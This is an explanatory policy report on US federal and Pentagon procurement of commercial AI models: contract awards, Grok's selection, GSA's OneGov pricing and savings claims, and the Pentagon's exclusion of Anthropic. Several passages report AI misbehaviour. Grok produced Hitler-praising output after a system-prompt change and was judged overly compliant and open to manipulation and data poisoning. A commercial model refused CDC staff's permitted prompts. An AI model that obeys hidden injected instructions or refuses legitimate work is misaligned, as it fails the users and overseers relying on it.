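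It is also unclear whether every document is final. In one, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that both parties now call this document a draft that the Pentagon released by mistake. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this one was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The rest of the release therefore warrants some caution, although in its statements OpenAI did not dispute the other provisions. The other three companies did not comment.

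### The dispute over xAI

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", six days before the company received its award. Khlaaf attributed the episode to a change xAI had made to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. A military version could have different instructions, so soldiers would not necessarily get the same answers. But the episode showed that xAI could release a change without first catching its drastic effects.

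Some critics were more concerned about how xAI got the award. Elon Musk, who controls the company, had recently spent months in the White House cutting federal spending. According to The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*, the programme had been in development since the Biden administration. Glenn Parham, a former technical lead at CDAO, told NBC News that there had been no talks with xAI before Parham left in March 2025. A former contracting official said the award "came out of nowhere", while other companies had been under consideration for months.

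None of this proves favouritism. xAI was only two years old (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*), so it could hardly have been an obvious candidate when the programme began. Musk had also fallen out publicly with Trump, who had threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's companies (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A personal favour from the president therefore seems unlikely. But the quarrel does not explain why CDAO added xAI, and CDAO has not published an account of its selection that would settle the matter.

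In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent the Pentagon a letter about the contract. In *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from her office, she asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what xAI was supposed to deliver, and who would be accountable if Grok caused a security failure. She also saw no sign that the contract stopped Musk from using government data for other purposes. When DefenseScoop asked about the letter, a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department replies to members of Congress directly.

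The criticism came from the libertarian magazine Reason as well as from Democrats. Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies* objected to ideological bias in the models and singled out xAI and Anthropic.

The Pentagon then gave Grok a larger role. In January 2026 Hegseth announced that Grok would join Google's model on the Pentagon's network, which prompted a U.S. Senate letter (2026) citing Holocaust denial, racist content and sexual deepfakes of children. In late February, the press reported that xAI had reached a deal for classified systems. Days later, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that officials elsewhere in government had raised concerns about the model before the Pentagon approved it for classified use.

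These complaints are more relevant to military use than the Hitler posts, because some of them came from people who had reviewed Grok in a government setting. In a letter of March 15, Warren (2026) cited the Journal's main findings. The National Security Agency had found security concerns particular to Grok in a classified review. Reviewers also thought Grok was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety and later stepped down, partly out of a belief that safety had become an afterthought. Neither the review nor the memos are public, so this evidence is available only second-hand.

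GSA officials warned that Grok was overly compliant and easy to manipulate, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had already organised a letter from more than 30 organisations asking OMB to bar Grok from federal use. A model that does whatever it is asked will obey an intruder, or instructions hidden in a document that a user pastes in. This is a risk even for a military buyer, who might see compliance as an advantage because officers do not want a model that refuses lawful orders.

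In the March letter, Warren asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through the test and evaluation process typical of its other purchases. The Pentagon may have answered privately, but in July Warren (2026) complained that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the only detail the Pentagon had given about its AI contracts was that they allowed lawful operational use on classified systems.

### Doubts about testing

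Soon after the July awards, DefenseScoop tried to find out whether the Pentagon had vetted the models from all four companies before signing the agreements. According to its article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an official replied that the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototyping work and was applying risk management throughout, but declined to say more.

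Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought this was a missed opportunity. He would have liked a plain commitment to work with the companies on testing, and wanted to know whether they had handed over their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. With the weights, the government could examine a model far more thoroughly than by sending it questions. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights, and pointed to its own safety testing and an international certification. The other three companies did not respond.

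Khlaaf argued that proper testing usually takes much longer than CDAO had spent on the awards, and that the models would probably fail the standards for critical military systems. She also cited the Pentagon's recent decision to halve its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new systems work in realistic conditions. The cut reduced the Pentagon's capacity for independent testing, but it may not have affected these four agreements, since the office might not have examined $2 million prototypes anyway.

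In the Pentagon's defence, a prototype is a reasonable way to find out whether something works. Its Task Force Lima had also spent almost 18 months studying generative AI and, in December 2024, broadly endorsed its use with technical guardrails, as Breaking Defense reported. Even Khlaaf accepts that some experimental contracts don't need a prior risk assessment, but she thinks these did because the Pentagon said it would use the models for critical national security problems. She also worries that small errors in routine paperwork could accumulate and eventually affect military decisions.

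I find the case for testing during the prototype stage fairly persuasive for an isolated experiment, but much weaker once people rely on the results. Anthropic's technology was in use during the war with Iran by March 2026, less than eight months after the company signed its prototype agreement. Much of that use came through Palantir's platform. The Pentagon may well have tested the technology in secret, but it has published too little for outsiders to know what it tested or found.

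A U.S. Senate letter later criticised the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy for not addressing governance and neglecting meaningful testing, though the letter accepted that rapid adoption of commercial AI was a legitimate goal.

### GenAI.mil

The companies' models reached ordinary Pentagon staff through GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025. Google's Gemini came first, and Hegseth announced the addition of Grok in January 2026. When the Pentagon announced its new agreements for classified networks in May, SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that the participating companies' products would also be available through the site. It is unclear how much of GenAI.mil the four prototype agreements paid for. A general-purpose chatbot also differs from the specialised agents that CDAO had set out to develop.

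The Pentagon's main evidence of success is the number of users. In May 2026 it said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used the site in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. This very fast rollout for a government system shows that the Pentagon could give a large workforce access to commercial models on an approved network, and that many people were at least curious enough to try them.

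The average user also appears to have written few prompts. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 100 million prompts, the average was about 15 to 77 per user over the five months, or roughly 3 to 15 a month. Someone who relies on a chatbot for daily work can write that many in a morning. Probably a minority of users wrote many prompts and a large number logged in only a few times. The count of agents is even harder to interpret, because the Pentagon did not say what qualified as an agent or how many people kept using them.

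Light use can still be worthwhile. Shanahan said in 2025 that Pentagon staff were already using commercial chatbots without permission, and an approved site is safer. But that benefit depends on how much unapproved use GenAI.mil replaced. The user count does not measure that, or how often the answers were right, how much time they saved, or whether staff used them for anything more consequential than rewriting emails.

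Warren made a similar objection in July 2026, pointing out that the Pentagon had offered only usage figures as evidence of success. She asked how it chooses a model for a particular task and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of suppliers' models. GenAI.mil would be a convenient place to run such tests, since the Pentagon could put the same question to several models and have its own experts grade the answers.

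## One-dollar AI subscriptions for government agencies

Most civilian agencies can get commercial chatbots through GSA's price list. In August 2025, GSA announced OneGov offers that gave an agency a year of ChatGPT or Claude for $1, or Gemini for 47 cents. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their flat prices with discounts on metered use. An agency that paid $1 may now owe thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars, depending on how its staff use the tools.

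### How the offers work

GSA negotiates a price with the product's maker, and a reseller often then adds the offer to a GSA schedule contract it already holds. Carahsoft did this for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washington Technology's *GSA dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). Agencies must still get quotes and document their choice under the ordinary rules, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*, the portal where they look up the offers. A reseller's executive quoted in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* thought the press releases had made the programme sound bigger than it was, and described a OneGov deal as "like any other line item" on the schedule.

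These were the main AI offers on their original terms:

| Company | Price | Term | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | One year, plus 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models | ChatGPT Enterprise |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | Up to one year | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | 12 months | Gemini for Government, including search, video generation and ready-made agents |
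| xAI | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | 18 months, to March 2027 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, with engineers to help set them up |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | To March 2027 | Enterprise Pro, a research tool that runs several companies' models |
| Microsoft | Free for the first year | Varies | Copilot, alongside discounts on Microsoft 365 and cloud services |

GSA also reached a deal with Meta for discounted access to its open models, according to Briefly's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says*. Meta is not on GSA's current price lists. The discount probably mattered little, since anyone can download those models for free.

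Sources, including GSA's own pages, disagree about whether Claude cost $1 per agency or $1 per user. GSA (2025) announced the offer at $1 per agency, and *GSA OneGov Initiative*, the purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft, also gives a price per organisation, so the price was originally per agency. By summer 2026, however, GSA's portal listed the offer at $1 per user, and press reports on the deal's last months also used that figure. GSA may have changed the unit or mislabelled it. For an agency with 1,000 employees, the difference is $999, which is trivial compared with the normal price of such software.

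Some of the offers were for entry-level versions. According to Carahsoft's guide, the $1 Claude deal covered only the Haiku and Sonnet models, not Opus, Anthropic's larger model at the time. GSA (2025) described an "upgrade path" from the 42-cent Grok offer to subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits and closer alignment with federal security standards. An agency that liked the cheap version would therefore have had reasons to pay for a better one even before the offer expired.

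### USAi

Agencies that had not chosen a product could try several on USAi, a secure site that GSA launched in August 2025. Staff can use it to chat with different companies' models, generate code and summarise documents. Programmers can connect their own software to the models through a single API (application programming interface). GSA made the site free at first and presented it as a way to compare models before buying. Agencies can rerun tests on a model to check whether its performance has slipped, or how likely it is to disclose information it should not, according to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*. GSA removed Claude from the site in February 2026, during the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

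MeriTalk reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. GSA had announced in April that it would start charging agencies, according to Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* dates the change to September 1. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of the models they use, but GSA's public price list does not give the fee amount.

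Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, argues in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* that USAi still saves agencies months of security approvals and repeated pilots. That may well be worth paying for, but the charge began just as the cheap offers were running out, when agencies had the most reason to compare suppliers.

### How many people use the tools

GSA's best-known figure counts people with access to the tools, whether or not they used them. In April 2026, GSA reported nearly 3.4 million users at 70 government organisations, including 16 of the largest agencies, according to MeriTalk. A month later, Birgit Smeltzer, director of GSA's Office of IT Products, said more than 120 orders had made the technology available to those 3.4 million people. Garland (2026), a procurement lawyer, notes in *The coming AI reckoning* that this is somewhat more than the estimated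 size of the whole federal workforce. GSA may have counted some people more than once, since an agency can take up several offers.

OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says that more than one million government employees have access to ChatGPT, and a spokesperson has said that this includes state and local staff. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude. According to MeriTalk, it also said that weekly active users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February and that usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year.

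Anthropic's figures concern actual use, but without a starting number they can't be converted into a number of people. February is also a poor baseline, because the administration moved to exclude Anthropic that month and Claude returned to civilian agencies only later. None of these figures gives the number of federal employees who regularly use any of the products.

### From a flat dollar to a metered bill

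The new deals charge by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write. Suppliers can count the tokens in a request, including any attached documents, and in the answer. Summarising a long report therefore costs more than summarising a short email, and using an agent to work through hundreds of files costs much more than either.

OpenAI was the first to switch. Its agreement, which GSA announced in September 2026, runs from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028. It gives agencies 50% off token charges with no minimum spend, and includes GSA's new contract terms for AI. OpenAI also waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, and it extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments. Anthropic followed on October 27 with 40% off and no minimum spend for the same range of governments. GSA's current price list, *Buy SI*, gives January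 2029 as the end date.

Google has kept its old price of 47 cents. It extended the offer in September and again in November, this time until February 28, 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

An agency with 1,000 employees, each sending ChatGPT ten requests a day on 250 working days a year, would use 10 billion tokens a year if each request and its answer together took 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. At an assumed list price of $5 per million tokens, the discount would cut the agency's annual bill from $50,000 to $25,000.

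Suppose 50 of the employees are programmers who also run coding agents, and each programmer uses 4 million tokens per working day. That adds 50 billion tokens, which cost $125,000 after the discount.

| Situation | Yearly bill |
|---|---|
| Original OneGov offer | $1 |
| New offer, chat only | $25,000 |
| New offer, chat and coding agents | $150,000 |
| Same use as the row above, without the discount and with the $15 monthly fee | $480,000 |

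The licence fee and the discount are OpenAI's published terms. The token price is a round number, since prices vary by model and suppliers usually charge more for output than for input. The programmers in this example are 5% of the staff but account for five-sixths of the $150,000 bill. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, describes the same problem in private companies, where a few heavy users can generate most of the cost (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

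The metered price may be reasonable. Before the $1 offer, the government had contracted to pay $191 per user per year for ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that rate, the agency in the example would have paid $191,000, more than it owes under the new offer even with the coding agents. An agency whose staff rarely use the tool would now pay very little. But metered pricing is hard to budget for, because agencies set their budgets well in advance and can't easily predict how many tokens their staff will use.

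Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, expects the change to slow federal use of AI over the next eight to ten months. He said agencies were starting to cap daily tokens, as have private companies that once urged everyone to use AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. He suggested open models, which agencies can run on their own computers, as a cheaper alternative. At the same event, Justin Herman, of the AI coding company Cognition, recommended fixed-price contracts tied to results, because contracts that pay for consumption tend to increase it. Herman sells to the government himself, but his point about incentives seems right.

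### What the savings claim measures

By October 2026, GSA estimated OneGov's savings at more than $1.8 billion, including about $1.6 billion from AI. A spokesperson explained the method for Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). GSA subtracts the price paid from the commercial list price and multiplies the difference by the quantity bought. Where it lacks purchase data, it adds savings reported by suppliers. It calls the total "estimated cost avoidance".

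This approach is reasonable for software that agencies would have bought anyway, although large customers often pay less than list price. The Transportation Department, for example, needed an office suite, and executives at Google and Carahsoft say OneGov made the department's five-year, $89 million Google Workspace contract possible. Such products account for only about $200 million of the claimed savings.

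The AI savings are harder to believe, because the method assumes that agencies would have bought the same products, in the same quantities, at list price. Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1* gives the usual 2025 price as about $60 per user per month, or $720 a year, nearly four times the $191 the government had already negotiated. Agencies also had little reason to limit licences when they paid $1 for the whole organisation, and they would surely have bought fewer at $191 or $720 each.

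If agencies took up one million ChatGPT licences under the $1 offer, they would have saved $720 million compared with the usual commercial price, or $191 million compared with the earlier government price. The saving falls to about $48 million if they would have bought only a quarter as many licences at the earlier government price. GSA has not published enough detail to show how many licences it counted in its savings total or how much of that total came from suppliers' own reports. But its September figures of $1.4 billion in AI savings and 3.5 million employees with access work out at $400 per person, more than twice the earlier government price of ChatGPT.

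Agencies got a year of useful software for almost nothing. The $1.6 billion is best understood as the value of the discounts at list prices. Without them, the government would probably have spent more, but by much less than $1.6 billion. The figure also doesn't measure what agencies gained from using the tools. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, has said it is still an open question how to calculate the return on investment.

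Under metered pricing, the method makes claimed savings rise with an agency's usage, along with its bill. At a 50% discount, every dollar the agency spends on tokens also counts as a dollar saved. Anthropic estimates that its new agreement could save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, the government would have to buy Claude usage with a list price of $2.5 billion and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion.

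### Lock-in and smaller rivals

Critics see the cheap offers as an investment in later sales. *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (Edwards, 2025) warned within weeks of the first deals that the government could become reliant on a few companies. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, filed protests with GAO, which hears complaints about federal contract awards. His company, Ask Sage, sells government customers a platform that works with several AI models, so it had to compete with products priced at almost nothing.

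Ask Sage argued that the OpenAI and Anthropic deals evaded procurement rules, lacked required security authorisations and misled agencies about costs and capabilities, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Ask Sage then protested the Google deal on similar grounds, including the risk of vendor lock-in, as Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports.

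GAO, the usual forum for competitors' complaints about federal contracts, never ruled on whether the offers were proper. In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), it dismissed the protest over Claude because GSA had made the offer by modifying Carahsoft's existing contract, and GAO does not review how agencies administer contracts. It dismissed the ChatGPT protest on the same day for the same reason.

Garland makes the fullest case that agencies will find it hard to switch suppliers. Agencies can easily move documents and chats, but models they have fine-tuned (trained further on their own material) generally stay on the supplier's platform, as do custom agents built with that supplier's tools. He also predicts that staff will become attached to a familiar chatbot. He warns that after 30 years a $1 deal might become like the Department of Veterans Affairs' Microsoft contract, which is worth $930 million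 a year. The comparison is weak because Microsoft became entrenched through many connected products, and a chatbot is easier to replace.

A closer precedent is Microsoft's offer of a free security upgrade to government customers after a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s. ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* reports that switching to a competitor after the trial would have been so cumbersome and costly that customers had little choice but to pay the higher subscription fees. A former Microsoft salesperson said the plan succeeded beyond what the company's staff had imagined. Microsoft says its only aim was to meet an urgent government request for better security.

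GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in. It argues that agencies can still choose among products, that suppliers still compete for each order, and that buying as one customer gets agencies better prices. The offers also came from several companies, and most of the first ones lasted only about a year. In FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, Smeltzer says some agencies have used the deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, but also that prices will "eventually increase".

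The argument about choice is stronger than the one about bargaining power. A large buyer usually gets a discount by promising to buy a lot, but the government promised neither OpenAI nor Anthropic any minimum spend. OpenAI also gives a small town the same 50% discount as a federal department. The companies' desire for government customers probably explains the prices better than GSA's negotiating does. Still, with no minimum, an agency can stop using a product without paying a penalty, and because several suppliers are available, it can switch to another.

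Agencies can also now avoid some technical lock-in. Garland and Chaillan objected that the first offers generally covered chatbots but not API access, which an agency needs to build software that can switch between models. Anthropic's October agreement includes its API, and USAi offers one that connects to several companies' models. Neither solves the problem of moving a fine-tuned model or custom agent, so an agency that builds heavily on one platform will still find it expensive to leave.

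Smaller suppliers have more reason to complain, because competition among OpenAI, Google and xAI does not help a company that cannot afford to give its product away for a year. GSA made its first direct OneGov agreement with a small business in October 2026, eighteen months after the programme began, according to MeriTalk. The business, US AI of Maryland, offers up to 30% off its software and two-week pilots for $1. Its platform lets agencies choose among approved models, which is similar to what Ask Sage was selling when it protested.

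## The demand for any lawful use and the break with Anthropic

Within months of awarding Anthropic its prototype agreement, the Pentagon asked the company to drop its usage policy and let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human. By early March 2026, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, and much of the civilian government had stopped using Claude.

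The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic in August. She described the facts as undisputed. Many rest on statements by Anthropic's staff that the government did not rebut, so it helps to compare them with what officials said at the time.

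### Claude Gov and its usage policy

Anthropic built the Claude Gov models for national security customers, using their feedback. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic describes them as better than its ordinary models at handling classified information, working in critical languages and analysing cybersecurity data. They are also less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threats. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

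In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were using the commercial model instead of such a version, and it refused some of their prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The government later cited the episode against Anthropic in court. The District Court saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the fix or thought anyone had introduced the refusals maliciously.

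In commercial Claude, technical safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built its two restrictions into its models as well as its contracts. Training might therefore lead Claude to decline some forbidden requests, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

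Anthropic's standard policy bars customers from designing weapons, exploiting cyber vulnerabilities and watching people without their consent. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still barred the two disputed uses, as it always had.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio in August 2025, remembers much stricter terms. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning missile or bomb strikes, and said such a contract belonged with an insurance company. He may have been reading restrictions that Anthropic later dropped, since by February 2026 the company was listing operational planning among Claude's military uses.

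Once a model is running on a Pentagon network, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, the company would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test and approve before use. If Anthropic stopped supplying new models after learning that an officer was using Claude to compile files on American protesters, the officer would still have the old one.

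These arrangements do not seem to have worried the Pentagon at first. After 18 months of vetting, its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both restrictions were in force.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth turned the demand into a general rule on January 9, 2026, in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He told the Pentagon's acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

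Hegseth addressed the memorandum to his officials, so it bound suppliers only when those officials wrote the "any lawful use" term into contracts. They had already asked Anthropic to accept that term in the autumn. But a department-wide rule probably left Michael with less room to compromise, because exempting Anthropic would have required an exception to Hegseth's order.

The same paragraph forbids models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. This is a separate problem from usage restrictions, because slanted answers make a model worse for any customer, while a contractual ban on surveillance does not change the model's answers. Officials later treated the two complaints as one.

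Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of models not doing what people intend. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely because of the alignment risk. Hegseth also wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. That would make the military more dependent on a steady supply from each company, which matters because withholding the next model is one of the few things a supplier can do about a use it dislikes.

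### What "any lawful use" permits

Under this term, existing law sets the limits on a model, and the law is loose on both of the points in dispute.

Government agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In her July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Warren wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. If an office lawfully bought a year of phone location records covering a large city, an analyst could work out by hand where one person lives, worships and goes to protest. AI agents could do the same for half a million people, which an analyst could not. "Any lawful use" would let the office have AI agents build all half a million profiles unless some other rule forbade it.

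Michael says the Pentagon has no interest in doing this and that domestic surveillance is "not our business". According to Pirate Wires, the Pentagon uses commercial data to adapt its AI systems and build better intelligence profiles by learning how people generally behave. That may be all it wants, but the contract term would not limit it to that use, and a future secretary might want more.

Warren notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The main constraint is Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not clearly require a person to approve each attack, and Warren asked Hegseth how the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

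The directive is also the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without going to Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the update that Trump ordered in June 2026 could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore accepts any later changes to the rules, unless its contract holds the Pentagon to the current ones. The Pentagon's lawyers would normally be the first to judge whether a use was lawful, and few outsiders could dispute their judgment if the use was on a classified network.

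### The negotiations

The talks over putting Claude on GenAI.mil began in autumn 2025. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause covering "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and subcontractors. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft language from December 4 until March 4.

Their worst early disagreement was over missile defence. Michael says he asked Anthropic's leaders in December what would happen if hypersonic missiles were approaching and the military had 90 seconds to respond. He says they replied that this might be an exception to the policy, but that he should call them each time he needed one. An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that the accusation was "patently false" and that every draft Anthropic proposed would have allowed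 missile defence.

This exchange is the source of a serious charge in the Pentagon's later case, that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction beyond its usage policy. That finding does not settle what somebody said in a meeting, and Michael insists that 20 people in the room could confirm his version. His account also suggests that Anthropic was fairly flexible. He says it granted an exception for lasers that shoot down drone swarms and was open to automated missile defence in space. But if the company did offer exceptions by telephone, Michael was right to object, because it could also have refused them.

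In the new year the two men argued mostly about principle. On January 15, Amodei explained his proposed guardrails in detail and said they reflected Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes" rather than doubts about the Pentagon's expertise. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the guardrails "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael also wrote that his department does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons.

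That last point made a compromise on weapons much harder. Anthropic was willing to allow systems that shoot down missiles, which suggests it distinguished between defending against objects and attacking people. Michael had a practical reason to reject that distinction, because software that guides a drone to intercept another drone could also guide it to a truck. But Anthropic could hardly accept a general permission for autonomous weapons just because some of them are defensive.

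The two sides also argued in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies in a long essay published in January, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Press reports based on unnamed sources annoyed both Amodei and Michael. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was leaking to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who dislike Trump. He inferred this largely from the coverage, which focused on surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than the other subjects of the talks. The simpler explanation for that focus is that the two sides disagreed on those two points.

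### Questions about a raid

Michael says the "trigger point" came after US forces captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The military had used Claude in the raid through Palantir's software. Someone at Anthropic later asked Palantir about Claude's role, and a senior Palantir executive, alarmed by what sounded like disapproval, told the Pentagon.

Michael took the question as an attempt to get classified information and an implied threat. He thought Anthropic might decide the raid had broken its terms, and then withdraw the software or add a guardrail that would stop a future operation. Anthropic says it has raised no concerns with partners outside routine technical discussions.

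Michael swore that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the technology in an operation, but the court record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no action to stop this use, and Amodei told officials before the Pentagon excluded the company that he did not object to the use.

Anthropic could not have interfered with an operation under way, because it has no access to deployed models. Michael's worry is more reasonable for later operations, since a dispute over what the terms allowed might have ended Palantir's contract with Anthropic. But in his later memorandum on the designation, Michael wrote that the terms "clearly permitted" the use that Anthropic had questioned, which would mean the existing policy had not prevented it.

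### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he brought his deputy, two under secretaries, his chief spokesperson and the Pentagon's top lawyer. One official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source thought it was cordial.

Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He said nothing about the models being insecure. But he said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

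The Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts that national defence requires. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior official told Axios that the aim this time was to force Anthropic to adapt its model, without any safeguards. A defence consultant thought Anthropic could contest this in court by arguing that the Act is for speeding up production of commercially available goods, while Claude Gov is custom-built software.

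Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treats Anthropic as a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to national security. The threats are logically compatible, since a government could consider a product vital but its maker's terms dangerous, and compel the maker to change them. But officials who really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models would be unlikely to order its engineers to retrain one for use in combat. An official quoted by Axios before the meeting gave a more practical reason for persisting with the company, saying "we need them and we need them now".

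The Pentagon then sent new contract language. Anthropic said the apparent compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Neither side has published the full draft. Near the end of the talks, the Pentagon apparently asked Anthropic to delete a clause on the bulk acquisition and analysis of data, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive's summary of an internal memo by Amodei. The evidence is thin, but it fits the rest of the record. Without that clause, the purchased location data in the earlier example would have been available for analysis.

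On February 26, Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Michael responded on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military personally.

### The exclusion

Trump posted his order on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth then accused the company on X of arrogance, betrayal and trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

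The four main orders differ considerably in scope:

| Date | Order | Who had to stop doing what | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump's post | All federal agencies: using Anthropic's technology | At once, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon |
| February 27 | Hegseth's post | All military contractors, suppliers and partners: any commercial activity with Anthropic | At once, though Anthropic was to serve the Pentagon for up to six months |
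| March 3 | Formal determination under Section 3252 | Anthropic: supplying products or services for purchases involving national security systems | At once, with 30 days to appeal |
| March 5 | Memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer | Pentagon components: using Anthropic's products on any department system or network | Within 180 days |

Hegseth's post was by far the broadest for private companies. Read literally, it would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that he had no legal power to do this and that a designation could affect only the use of Claude on Pentagon contract work. The formal letter was closer to Anthropic's reading. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that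 the vast majority of them were unaffected. The March 5 memorandum then widened the exclusion again, to every Pentagon system, and told officials to write it into current and future contracts. (The Pentagon also sent Anthropic a notice under a second statute, Section 4713.)

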